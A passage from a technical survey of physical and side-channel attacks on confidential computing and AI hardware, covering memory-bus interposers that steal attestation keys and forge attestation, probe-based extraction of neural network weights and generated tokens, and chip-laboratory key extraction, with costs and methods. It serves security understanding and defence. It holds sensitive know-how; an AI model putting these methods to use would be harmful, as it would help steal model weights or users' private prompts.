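The attacker has read the secret, 1011, using only a dictionary with two entries and without learning the encryption key. If the CPU also mixed in a counter that increased with every write, the five writes would produce five unrelated ciphertexts and the dictionary would be useless.

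A dictionary works only when there are few possible values. Memory encryption of this kind typically handles 16 bytes at a time, enough for sixteen 8-bit weights, which have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations. That is too many to list, so an attacker can't use this method to read a model's weights as they pass through CPU memory. A better target is a short cryptographic key that a program processes a few digits at a time. With the right key, the attacker doesn't need to break the encryption, because the owner will send the weights voluntarily.

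### TEE.fail

In *TEE.fail*, an attack disclosed in October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues targeted the key that an Intel server uses to authenticate its own attestation. TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for the protected area that confidential computing creates.

Chuang and colleagues' interposer monitors traffic on DDR5, the current generation of server memory. They built their set-up for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment and ordinary soldering tools. An earlier estimate had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

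The device could observe only one of the server's 16 memory channels. This was enough because the attackers also controlled the operating system, so they could move the data they wanted onto that channel and make the CPU write it to memory instead of keeping it in internal caches. A malicious operator normally has this kind of control.

To sign a statement, the CPU's software multiplies a point on a mathematical curve by a secret number. To save time, it first prepares a table of multiples, one for each possible value of a group of digits, and then looks up the entry for each group in the secret number. The attackers recorded the ciphertext of every entry as the software wrote the table. They then matched each later look-up to an entry, which revealed the next group of digits. One signature gave them enough to calculate the signing key.

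Programmers often protect such code by making its running time independent of the secret. This doesn't help here, because the leak comes from repeated values, not timing. On an AMD server, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine running OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, even though OpenSSL's signing code had this protection. AMD's newest processors also hide ciphertexts from the hypervisor, but a tap on the wires can still capture them.

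Intel's attestation service correctly rated the Intel machines as fully updated. With a stolen key, the attackers could sign any statement about any machine. An attacker could therefore buy a server, extract its key at home and use the key to pose as a protected machine. If a model owner sends weights to any server that passes attestation, guards at a reputable data centre would not prevent this attack. A company that runs its model only on its own guarded servers is much less exposed.

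### A GPU report that fits any machine

Chuang and colleagues ran GPU work without protection and still passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in another computer as their own.

This worked because nothing in the GPU's report tied it to a particular virtual machine. The report can show only that a genuine Nvidia GPU in confidential mode exists somewhere. Normally the CPU's quote makes up for this by showing that the virtual machine started with trustworthy software, which can be relied on to request the report from its own GPU. Once an attacker forges the quote, their software can request the report from any GPU. A fresh random number from the customer, the usual protection against reuse of old reports, wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker can forward the number to the other GPU and return the resulting report.

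The researchers demonstrated the technique on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala Network. One was a web interface for a language model. An operator who did the same could read the prompts of every user who trusted the hardware to keep them private.

Ordinary network connections have a similar gap. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol that adds attestation to an encrypted connection. An attacker can let the client check a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the connection, and none stopped the diversion. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

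### WireTap, Battering RAM and DDRop

TEE.fail followed two attacks on DDR4, the previous generation of memory. One of them, WireTap, came from the same group and also read signals from the memory bus. It targeted SGX, an older Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that WireTap obtained a signing key in less than 45 minutes.

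Battering RAM interferes with the memory rather than only observing memory traffic. Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, explains that the attack's interposer makes two addresses lead to the same memory cell. The attacker can then copy encrypted data from one place to another and have the CPU decrypt it there. A team at KU Leuven in Belgium built the device for less than 50 euros.

Intel recommended the cryptographic integrity mode in its recent server CPUs as a partial defence against Battering RAM. This mode attaches a check value to data in memory so that the CPU can detect some kinds of tampering. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed how much protection this mode gives on DDR5.

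Their interposer makes the memory module discard selected writes without the CPU detecting the failure. When the CPU later reads from one of those addresses, it gets the old data, which still decrypt correctly. The researchers compare this to a locked notebook without dates or page numbers, whose owner can't tell that the latest entry is missing.

| Attack | Memory | Cost | What the device does | Main result |
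|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap, 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Listens | Signing key for Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | DDR4 | Under $50 | Redirects addresses | Reads and changes SGX memory; fakes AMD attestation |
| TEE.fail, 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Listens | Signing keys for Intel SGX and TDX; keys from AMD virtual machines |
| DDRop, 2026 | DDR5 | $159 in parts | Drops writes | Full control of TDX virtual machines; fakes TDX attestation |

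The price for DDRop assumes a batch of ten and excludes labour and development. The device can be installed in minutes and runs at the memory's full speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers were bulky and had to slow the memory down, which a careful operator might have noticed.

On Intel servers in the default mode, DDRop can switch a customer's virtual machine into a debugging state that lets the hypervisor read its memory. Each attempt has a 50% chance of success. The cryptographic integrity mode blocks this attack on other customers' machines. But even in that mode, attackers can start their own virtual machine with a back door and replace the record of its initial contents with that of a trusted program. The CPU then signs a valid quote for the false record. The effect on AMD servers is more limited, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

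Because of DDRop, a better link between the two statements would only partly fix the problem for GPUs. With TEE.fail, the attackers had to borrow a GPU report from elsewhere. With DDRop, the rogue virtual machine could run on a genuine server with a genuine GPU in confidential mode. Both chips would sign attestations for it, so the model owner would have no reason to withhold the key.

### Whose job is physical security?

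Intel and AMD don't dispute these results, but say their products were never meant to withstand physical attacks. Intel took this position in response to TEE.fail, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives it as the reason AMD plans no fix. Both companies repeated it about DDRop.

There is a reasonable case for this, because the CPU makers designed the server versions for data centres, where the operator controls who enters. There, the encryption still protects a customer from other tenants, intruders who take over the hypervisor and remote administrators. These people far outnumber those who can open a server.

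But the customers who gain most from confidential computing are those who don't trust the operator, and the operator has physical access to the machines. Nvidia treats the host operating system, the hypervisor and the cloud provider as untrusted in its design for confidential AI. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises that sensitive work can run securely "even in shared or cloud environments". A customer could easily take this to cover an attack by a cloud provider's technician with a $159 circuit board, but the CPU makers, on whose chips the GPU's protection depends, exclude that case.

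Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain services that let anyone add a server, in any location, as long as it passes attestation. De Meulemeester and colleagues add ordinary data-centre risks: an insider or contractor with access to the racks, a memory module altered during shipping, or an authority that compels the operator to grant access. All of these require only brief, one-time physical access, after which the attack runs in software.

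Attestation alone doesn't show where a machine is. Flashbots, a research group that works on Ethereum, points out that the signed statement looks the same whether the server is in a large data centre or a garage.

The vendors' account of what their technical documents promised and the researchers' account of how people use the products are both correct. Defenders should treat confidential computing as protection against remote attackers and operators who don't touch the hardware. It needs locked racks, tamper detection or some other physical barrier to protect against anyone who can open the case.

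### Repairs, and attacks that need no tap

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that an update can't change the memory encryption of existing CPUs. New hardware could offer stronger protection, as older hardware did. The version of SGX for personal computers used encryption that varied with every write, which stopped this kind of eavesdropping. Intel dropped that protection on servers when it raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB. *TEE Anchor* calls it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix.

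For now, the remedies add evidence about who holds a machine. Some services check that a server is in a known cloud data centre, or accept only individual CPUs on an approved list. Intel suggests that owners identify their machines through the certificates of the CPUs they control, and *TEE Anchor* proposes that organisations vouch for their own machines. These measures would stop an attacker who has stolen a key from a server at home, provided the check doesn't rely on that same key.

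Relying on a list of approved machines at guarded sites means trusting the operator again, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary. The list doesn't protect against a technician with access to an approved machine, or against someone who extracted the CPU's key before the server arrived at the guarded site.

Physical barriers aren't a complete defence either, because software attacks have also broken AMD's protection. In April 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, in which a malicious host misdirects memory traffic while the server starts up. The host can then read confidential virtual machines and forge their attestation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. *Mior* (2026), published in September, achieves much the same by a different method. *Insecure Despite Proven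 Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract the secret from which an older AMD server processor derives its attestation key.

AMD listed firmware updates against Fabricked but plans none against the bus taps. An operator can therefore reduce the risk from software attacks by updating promptly, but must address the taps by controlling physical access to the server.

### What confidential mode costs

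Calculations on the GPU run at full speed in confidential mode because nothing inside the package is encrypted, but communication with the GPU is slower. On a B300, Verma and Drean measured 7.4 microseconds to launch one kernel in normal mode and 26 microseconds in confidential mode. If one step of a model launched 1,000 kernels separately, confidential mode would add almost 19 milliseconds. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the sequence of launches once and replaying it with a single command.

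The table compares confidential and normal mode on current Nvidia servers. The last column gives the number of GPUs needed in confidential mode to match the output of one GPU in normal mode, which is 1 divided by the share of throughput that remains.

| Work | GPUs | Throughput lost | GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, answering 1 request, short prompts | 8 B300 | 48% | 1.9 times |
| Kimi K2.6, answering 32 requests, long prompts | 8 B300 | 30% | 1.4 times |
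| Gemma 4 31B, answering 8 requests, short prompts | 1 B300 | 22% | 1.3 times |
| Gemma 4 31B, answering 8 requests, long prompts | 1 B300 | 11% | 1.1 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, training all weights | 8 B300 | 21% | 1.3 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA training | 8 B300 | 30% | 1.4 times |
| Gemma 4 31B, training all weights | 8 H200 | 18% | 1.2 times |
| Gemma 4 31B, LoRA training | 8 H200 | 32% | 1.5 times |

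Busy servers lose less because they do more useful work per exchange between the chips. For the same reason, training all the weights loses less than LoRA, which does less calculation in each step. Splitting a model over more GPUs increases the loss because the GPUs have to exchange results more often. Blackwell's network switches normally add up results from several GPUs, but they can't do this under confidential computing because they lie outside the protected area and can't work on encrypted data.

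Nvidia reports a much smaller loss, with confidential mode keeping up to 98% of normal inference performance. The two results are compatible because the answering tests in the table used vLLM, a popular model-serving program that had not been adapted to confidential mode. With software that Nvidia had adapted, Verma and Drean saw the time between tokens rise by as little as 1%. A well-tuned system can reach Nvidia's figure, but an operator who only switches the mode on should expect to lose more.

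For heavily loaded servers with unadapted software, Verma and Drean suggest planning for a loss of about 14% on Hopper and 25% to 30% on Blackwell. Most of their results come from a single run in each mode, so small differences between rows mean little. Their employer makes its money from confidential computing and so has a reason to play down the losses, but the losses it reports are well above Nvidia's figures.

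Once Linux and other software support it, a newer design called TEE-I/O should let data skip the bounce buffer by encrypting it in hardware at the edge of each device. TEE-I/O speeds up the link to the GPU but doesn't change how CPU memory is encrypted, so an interposer on the memory bus would still work.

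## Reading weights with a probe on the chip

Memory encryption does not hide the arithmetic inside a GPU, because the GPU computes with unencrypted weights. An attacker who can hold a probe close to the chip can therefore target that arithmetic instead of the memory bus.

A layer's output is a weighted sum, which a GPU usually builds up a few products at a time. It keeps the running total, called a partial sum, in a register and overwrites it at each step. Suppose the weights are 3, 1 and 6, and the inputs are 2, 4 and 1:

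| Step | Running total | Register in binary | Digits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 00000 | None |
| Add 2 × 3 | 6 | 00110 | 2 |
| Add 4 × 1 | 10 | 01010 | 2 |
| Add 1 × 6 | 16 | 10000 | 3 |

The number of flipped digits depends on the old total, the input and one new weight. An attacker who knows the inputs and has already found the first weight also knows the old total, 6. They can predict the flips for every possible second weight across many different inputs, then keep the weight whose predictions best match the measurements. They can find the third weight in the same way.

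Faster GPU instructions tend to add more products before they overwrite the register, which forces the attacker to guess more weights together.

| Hardware and number format | Weights added per overwrite | Combinations to try |
|---|---|---|
| Jetson Nano, 16-bit numbers | 1 | About 35,000, for weights from −5 to 5 |
| Jetson Orin Nano, 8-bit whole numbers | Up to 4 | Up to 4.3 billion |
| RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, 16-bit numbers | 8 | 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸ |

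### Finding the right place and moment

*BarraCUDA*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, describes an attack on the weights of neural networks running on two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. Most of the work was finding where on the board and when during the calculation each weight affected the signal.

The attackers practised on a device of the same type, where they could set the weights themselves. They recorded one set of traces with a weight held fixed and another with it changing at random. Where the two sets differed by more than chance would explain, the signal depended on that weight. They repeated this test at different positions to find the best spot for the probe, and for each weight to find when it affected the signal.

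The best spots were sometimes beside the chip. On both boards the team measured between capacitors, small components that steady the chip's power supply. On the Orin Nano, the probe they used there detected no GPU signal over the chip itself, although a probe for higher frequencies detected one. A defender who covers only the chip may therefore leave a usable signal next to it.

A trace of the first layer on the Jetson Nano had 400,000 samples, only a few of which carried information about any one weight. The timing of the GPU's threads varies from run to run, so those samples appeared at different positions in different traces, and the team had to align the traces before comparing them.

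They also had to reverse-engineer the program that Nvidia's TensorRT software generates for each network, to learn the order in which the GPU adds the products. That order can differ between GPUs and between layers. This makes the preparation slow, but an attacker has to do it only once for each combination of hardware and software.

### What BarraCUDA recovered

The target was EfficientNet-B0, a widely used image network.

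| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| SMs | 1 | 8 |
| Weight format | 16-bit | 8-bit |
| Layers attacked | First two | First |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Traces needed, at most | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to record the traces | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to line them up | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Search time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |

The figure of 9,564 comes from the paper's summary table. It is hard to reconcile with the paper's text, which describes the same experiment as extracting "a kernel", meaning one filter, from the first two layers.

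At six minutes per parameter, one computer would take about 40 days to recover 9,564 parameters and 57 years to recover five million. Splitting the five million among 1,000 computers would cut the time to three weeks, which is possible because the search for one filter does not depend on the others in the same layer. *BarraCUDA* says that its own team could not afford a full extraction, but that a well-funded company or a state could.

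That estimate assumes that deeper layers leak as readily as the first two. The experiment gives little support for this, because the network used a real product's architecture but random weights. On the Orin Nano, the attack stopped after the first layer. That layer took a single input channel, like the brightness values of a grey image, so each overwrite added only one weight. In the second layer, each overwrite added four weights, and the team lacked the computing power to try all 4.3 billion combinations.

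Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access. The team did not test a data-centre GPU, but expected that an attacker would have to locate each SM and perhaps use several probes at once. That would be much more work on the H100, which has 132 SMs, than on the Orin Nano, which has eight.

### Adding up the threads

*BarraCUDA* predicted the signal of one thread and treated everything else on the chip as noise. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues attacked Tensor Cores, where one instruction multiplies the same weight by 16 inputs and overwrites 16 registers at about the same time. They predicted the bit flips in all 16 registers and added them up.

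A simplified case shows why this helps. If the 16 registers varied independently and by the same amount, and the rest of the chip added nothing to the signal, the flips in one register would have a correlation of only 0.25 with the total signal, while the flips in all 16 would have a correlation of 1. The number of traces needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, so an attacker who predicts all 16 needs about a sixteenth as many traces as one who predicts a single register. On a real chip, other circuits add noise that lowers both correlations, but the ratio between them stays the same.

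The attack recovered all 288 first-layer weights of a two-layer image network on a Jetson Orin Nano. The paper is unclear about how many traces this took. It gives an average of 300,000 traces per weight in one sentence and an average of 100,000 in the next, without explaining the difference.

The paper contrasts these figures with the "millions" that BarraCUDA needed. BarraCUDA did need that many for 16-bit weights on the older Jetson Nano, but it averaged 300,000 for 8-bit weights on the Orin Nano. Kraken's task was harder, with Tensor Cores and a clock running at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz, so equal numbers would still be progress. But nobody has measured both methods on the same traces, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

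A second refinement relies on a network applying the same weight many times in one run, as a filter moves across an image. In one favourable case, Horvath and colleagues combined the signals from three such moments and identified a single weight after about 10,000 traces. The probe's position still mattered most, and each position revealed only some of the moments.

Both results relied on setting three of every four inputs to zero. Attacking all four weights together would take a longer search, and Horvath and colleagues expect it to need more traces too.

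### Words and prompts from a Raspberry Pi

A probe can also pick up the text a model is generating. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, October 2026) reported an attack on Llama 3.2 1B running on the CPU of a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a credit card.

They targeted the last step in producing a word. By then, the model has condensed the text so far into a list of 2,048 numbers, called the hidden state. It multiplies this list by a large table of weights to get a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the next token. On the Pi this multiplication takes about 22.5 milliseconds, and a magnetic probe against the underside of the board picks it up.

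The team recorded 120,750 traces while the model produced 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression". They turned each trace into an image showing how strong each frequency was over time, and trained an image classifier on most of them. The classifier identified the word in 97.2% of the remaining traces, compared with 2% for random guessing. With only 250 training traces per word, accuracy was 89%.

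A second method estimated the hidden state and then used the model's public weights to rank the whole vocabulary. For the same 50 words, the correct token ranked first 94.3% of the time. For 25 words outside the training set, it never ranked first, but it was in the top 100 in 67% of cases, with a median rank of 54. Wrong guesses often had a related meaning, such as "doctor" for "clinic", so they could still reveal that the user was asking about a medical matter.

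The evidence that prompts can be recovered is weaker. A third program reconstructed prompts from the estimated hidden state, and the reconstruction contained the right keyword in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. But every test prompt told the model to say "hello" followed by the keyword, so the keyword was also the word the model was about to write. The results do not show how well the method would recover a long question whose answer uses different words.

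The test conditions also favoured the attacker. The team fixed the CPU's clock speed, used an electrical signal from the board to mark the start of each calculation, and tested on traces from the same collection as the training traces. They suggested ways for a real attacker to do without these aids, but did not demonstrate them.

Some of this carries over to GPUs. A language model on a GPU performs the same last step with the same numbers, and an attacker can still get a public model's weights and a GPU to practise on. The method also needs only one trace for each word it recovers, whereas a correlation attack on weights needs many thousands of traces.

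The signal from a data-centre GPU differs from the Pi's. The score table of Llama 3.2 1B holds about 263 million weights, or 525 MB at 16 bits each. A data-centre GPU that reads 3 TB a second reads the whole table in about 0.2 milliseconds, less than a hundredth of the time on the Pi, and spreads the work over many SMs. If the GPU serves 32 users at once, the same multiplication processes 32 hidden states together. Alhalawani and colleagues leave GPUs to future work, so the risk to prompts on a busy server remains unmeasured. A single-user device with a small GPU is closer to what they tested.

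### From one layer to a whole model

An attacker copying a whole model has to recover its layers in order, because each layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs. *BarraCUDA* predicted that deeper layers would need no more traces than the first, but a later project that included three of its authors found that they needed more.

In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues simulated an attacker who sees a noise-free count of the flipped digits at every step. They then counted the traces the attacker needed to build a copy of the model that classified images as accurately as the original.

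| Target | Layers | Traces needed without noise |
|---|---|---|
| AES, a standard cipher (full key) | Not applicable | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image network | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

The number of traces needed grew exponentially with the network's depth, while the total number of weights made little difference. For ResNet-18, the attack still failed with 200,000 traces, after computing costs had passed $5,000.

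One cause is rounding. A 16-bit number keeps only about three significant decimal digits, so between 8 and 16 the available values are 0.0078 apart. Suppose the running total is 10, the input is 1 and the attacker must decide between a weight of 0.5 and the next possible value, about 0.5005. With either weight, the register holds 10.5 after rounding, so no measurement of it can separate the two guesses. This happens more often in longer sums, because the running total tends to be larger.

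The other cause is that a trained network discards information from layer to layer. When the input is a picture of a cat, the last layers keep little more than the fact that it is a cat. Many inputs to the deeper layers are zero or take only a few values, but a correlation attack needs inputs that vary. Networks with random weights behaved differently in the simulations, where their values either grew too large for the number format or shrank towards zero. Success against random weights, as in BarraCUDA, is therefore weak evidence that an attack would work on a trained model.

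The earlier survey by Horváth and colleagues was pessimistic for another reason. They added random errors to the weights of MobileNet, a small image network. Its accuracy stayed above 77.8% only when the altered weights had a correlation of more than 0.9994 with the originals, which was higher than any attack had achieved. Qaiss and colleagues found that real extraction errors do less harm than random ones. In most of them, the attack mistakes a weight for a neighbouring value, and the rounding that causes these mistakes also removes much of their effect later in the calculation. The copy of the small network made from 5,000 traces still contained wrong weights, but it was as accurate as the original.

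Noise increases the number of traces an attacker needs. In the simulation, a small amount of noise raised the number needed for the eight-layer network from 5,000 to about 200,000. Twice as much noise raised it to 400,000, and with four times as much, 800,000 traces were not enough. With a realistic level of noise, the first layer alone took more than 10 million traces.

These numbers may not apply directly to language models. The simulation used 16-bit totals, whereas the Tensor Cores in the Llama experiment on the RTX 4090 keep totals in 32 bits, which causes far less rounding. The simulation also predicted one register at a time, so it lacked the advantage of Kraken's combined predictions. Even so, Qaiss and colleagues know of no attack that has extracted every layer of a realistic trained model from such a device.

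An attacker can still benefit from recovering only part of a model. Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers that an attack had recovered and retrained the rest. The more layers they had, the less training data they needed to match the original, and the better the copy worked for designing inputs that fool the original.

### The search for 70 billion weights

Llama 3.2 1B on an RTX 4090 adds eight products before it overwrites a register. Guessing eight 16-bit weights together is hopeless, so Horvath and colleagues split the total into two parts:

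total = (target weight × its input) + everything else

If the attacker can hold "everything else" constant from trace to trace, they can guess it as a single 32-bit number without knowing the seven weights behind it. The target weight has 5,106 plausible values, or a little over 12 bits. Guessing both means searching about 44 bits, or 1.8 × 10¹³ candidates, for each weight. A model with 70 billion weights would require testing up to 1.2 × 10²⁴ candidates.

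The table gives a sense of scale, assuming that the attacker needs 4,000 averaged traces, each candidate takes one operation per trace, and one GPU performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. The small adapter is a set of 524,288 additional weights, explained below.

| Target | Candidates per weight | Candidates in total | Ideal time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion weights | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | About 156,000 years |
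| 70 billion weights | 5,106 | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ | 24 minutes |
| Small adapter | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 9.2 × 10¹⁸ | 14 months |
| Small adapter | 5,106 | 2.7 × 10⁹ | Under a second |

Any real program would take far longer than these times, and BarraCUDA's was at least 10,000 times slower. The comparison between the rows is more informative than the times themselves. The rows with 5,106 candidates apply to an attacker who already knows everything else in the sum, or who can observe each multiplication inside the Tensor Core separately. Horvath and colleagues did not try to observe the multiplications separately, because they could not tell exactly how Tensor Cores form their internal sums. If someone works that out and finds a usable signal, the search will hardly be an obstacle.

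Lower precision also shortens the search. Operators often store weights in 8 or even 4 bits to save memory. Eight 4-bit weights have 2³² possible combinations, about 4.3 billion, compared with 2¹²⁸ for eight 16-bit weights, so a defender should not count on the size of the search to protect a model for years.

Collecting the signals would still be hard, because the attacker would need usable traces for every weight in dozens of layers, on several large GPUs, with each layer depending on the ones before it. The evidence so far covers only one or two layers on small boards.

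### Why adapters are the nearer target

An attacker who targets a LoRA adapter needs only the weights that a developer has added to a public model. LoRA leaves each original grid of weights W as it is and adds the product of two thin grids:

adapted weights = W + B × A

In Llama 3.2 1B, a 2,048 × 2,048 grid has 4.2 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they have 2 × 8 × 2,048 = 32,768 weights, less than 1% as many. An adapter for one such grid in each of the model's 16 layers has 524,288 weights.

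Developers often merge an adapter into the model before they use it, as *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) notes, so the GPU never handles B and A separately. The attacker still needs only about 33,000 values per grid. Subtracting the public weights from the adapted ones leaves B × A, and with the sizes above, eight of its rows and eight of its columns are normally enough to calculate the rest. Rounding during the merge would make this calculation less exact.

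Encrypting the adapter file doesn't close this gap, because the GPU must compute with the decrypted weights. *LoREnc* (2026), a scheme for encrypting models and adapters on users' own devices, explicitly excludes physical side channels from its scope.

Horvath and colleagues consider the 44-bit search practical for an adapter if the attacker has enough computing power. On the ideal figures above, this is plausible for a small adapter, but nobody in the work described here has extracted an adapter of any size. Adapters are usually spread across many layers, so an attacker would also face the problems with depth that Qaiss and colleagues found. A company whose main asset is a small adapter on a device in customers' hands has more reason to worry than one that runs a large private model in a guarded building.

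### Heat sinks, batches and fixed embeddings

Heat sinks are a practical obstacle. The BarraCUDA team removed them from both boards and cooled the chips with a fan. A large GPU produces far more heat, and Horvath and colleagues warn that without proper cooling it may shut down or be damaged during an attack. A well-equipped laboratory could probably solve this. In a working data centre, an attacker would also have to take the server out of service and leave visible equipment on it for hours or days, so guards would have a good chance of noticing.

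Batching makes the attack only moderately harder. When the BarraCUDA team raised the batch size from 1 to 16, the thread count rose fourteenfold, but the number of traces needed rose only from about 300,000 to 500,000. A small GPU can't run all those threads at once, so a bigger batch mostly makes the calculation take longer.

In that experiment the attackers knew all 16 inputs. Batching protects a shared service because an attacker doesn't know the other customers' inputs. That protection disappears if the attacker runs the machine and can fill every batch with their own requests.

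Fixed embeddings are the most serious of the three. A language model converts each token into a fixed list of numbers, its embedding, before the first layer. Users can choose the tokens but not the numbers, so they can't set three inputs out of four to zero, as Kraken's attack on the image network did. They also can't easily vary one input while holding the others constant, which the 44-bit search requires. Even the figure of 1.2 × 10²⁴ candidates is therefore based on more control over the inputs than an attacker has with an ordinary language model.

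This obstacle comes from the combination of model and hardware, and it could weaken. If a GPU adds one product at a time, as the Jetson Nano did, the attacker needs known, varied inputs, which embeddings provide. For Tensor Cores, Horvath and colleagues suggest either reading the individual multiplications inside the core or using a laser to force part of the sum to a constant value. They tried neither method and think the laser may be impractical.

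## Attacks that need a chip laboratory or a factory

Chip makers find faults in their products using machines that can cut into a chip, image its layers and show which transistors are on. An attacker with the same machines can read a number's binary digits directly from the wires or memory cells that hold them, rather than inferring the number from thousands of noisy traces.

There seems to be no published case of such an attack on a data-centre GPU. The best-documented attacks are on security chips, microcontrollers (small single-chip computers) and FPGAs. Most recovered a short key, not a large body of data.

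### Needles on an internal wire

A focused ion beam (FIB) is a thin beam of charged atoms. At high current it cuts material away, and at low current it produces an image, as an electron microscope does. The chip industry uses FIBs for failure analysis and for editing circuits through the back of a chip, according to *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (2023). In an attack called microprobing, an attacker can use a FIB to open a path to an internal wire and add a metal contact, then touch the contact with a needle.

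In the best-known case, in 2010, the security engineer Christopher Tarnovsky attacked an Infineon chip from a family used to store computers' keys. A fine wire mesh covered the chip, and breaking the mesh would have disabled the chip. GCN's *Engineer shows how to crack a 'secure' TPM chip* (2010) reports that Tarnovsky mapped the mesh, bridged its circuits and made holes 3 micrometres across. The chip encrypted most of its data, but its processing core had to run unencrypted instructions, so he tapped the core's data bus. A GPU has a similar weak point because it also computes on unencrypted numbers.

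Tarnovsky practised on chips that he bought for pennies apiece and broke. Practising on data-centre GPUs would cost far more, and their transistors are much smaller.

In *Contact-to-Silicide Probing Attacks on Integrated Circuits and Countermeasures*, Covic, Shi and colleagues calculated whether an attacker could reach two neighbouring transistors from the back of a newer chip without accidentally connecting them. On a 14 nm chip, three of the four beams they modelled were fine enough. On a 7 nm chip, the hole could be at most 18 nm wide, but the finest beam made a 22 nm hole. Larger transistors with two to four parallel fins would still give the attacker enough room at 7 nm. These results have not been tested by experiment in the paper, and current data-centre GPUs use finer processes than 7 nm.

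The number of needles also limits probing. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues, 2020) puts the maximum on a commercial probe station at eight. That may be enough to read a key from a narrow bus, but a GPU moves its weights over thousands of wires at once.

### Keys read from a chip that no longer works

A chip can store a key permanently in antifuses, tiny insulating layers that the manufacturer or user breaks down to record a 1. The damage is too small for an ordinary electron microscope to show. Synopsys, which designs such memories, claimed that their contents were "virtually impossible to detect".

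In *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (2025), Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues read the data stored in antifuses on the RP2350, a cheap microcontroller from Raspberry Pi. They removed the metal layers and scanned the memory with a low-current ion beam, which charges each contact it hits. If the antifuse underneath has broken down, the charge drains away and the contact looks bright. Otherwise, the contact stays dark.

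Two neighbouring antifuses share each contact, so a spot is bright if at least one of them holds 1 and dark if both hold 0. The spots reveal the exact key if the neighbouring row is blank. Otherwise, they may leave few enough possibilities for a computer to try them all. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354 and a new hacking challenge* confirms that a later version of the chip still has the weakness.

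The attack also made an older cost estimate obsolete. That estimate assumed cutting out and imaging each antifuse separately, at about $3,000 per bit, or more than half a million dollars for a 256-bit key. With this attack, imaging the whole memory might take an extra day of machine time, but scanning for a single key takes only a few hours. At $400 to $600 an hour for the machine and an operator, five hours would cost $2,000 to $3,000.

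Stripping the chip destroys it, so this method can recover stored keys but not weights or prompts from a running GPU. An ion beam might reveal the attestation key fused into an Nvidia GPU, depending on the type of fuse and how the GPU protects the stored value, but nobody appears to have published an attempt.

### Light through the back of the silicon

Many layers of metal cover the front of a modern chip, but infrared light passes through the silicon at the back. Large chips usually sit face down in their package, so an attacker can expose the back by removing the heat sink and any lid, and may not need to cut into the silicon.

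In optical probing, the attacker shines a laser on a transistor and records the reflected light, which changes with the voltage there. The change is faint, so the attacker must make the chip repeat the same operation many times and average the recordings.

Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues used this technique on a 28 nm FPGA that decrypts its own configuration (*On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing*, 2017). They found the bus that carried the decrypted data and read the data there. Their laser spot was more than 1 micrometre wide, according to the University of Florida's *Lecture 19 Optical Inspection Applications* (2021), so an attacker doesn't need to see individual transistors. Recording the decrypted data took 43 minutes, according to slides from TU Graz (2021).

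Another method, laser logic state imaging, can read data that aren't changing. The attacker makes the supply voltage ripple at a known frequency and scans the chip with a laser. The reflected light varies at that frequency much more where a transistor is on than where it is off, so a scan of a memory cell shows whether it holds 0 or 1. Krachenfels and colleagues used this method to take snapshots of an FPGA's registers, and recovered a full encryption key even when they didn't know which registers held it.

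The registers must stay unchanged during the scan, so the attacker normally has to stop the chip's clock. Secure chips often generate their clock internally and erase their secrets if a sensor detects tampering. In *Chypnosis*, Mitard, Monfared and colleagues (2025) got round these protections on 28 nm FPGAs by lowering the supply voltage so fast that the circuits, including the sensors' alarm logic, stopped switching before they could respond. Memory cells need less voltage than logic does, so the data remained. The team then recovered secret bits both with a laser and by measuring how the power wiring reflected high-frequency signals.

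The same trick would probably be harder on a large GPU, which draws hundreds of amperes and has many capacitors that slow a voltage drop. That is a guess, because the experiment covered only FPGAs.

Switching the target off doesn't always protect it. *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* describes reading a key from an FPGA's battery-backed memory while the rest of the chip had no power. The attack took less than seven hours to develop.

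| Attack | Target | Cost | Time | Chips used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
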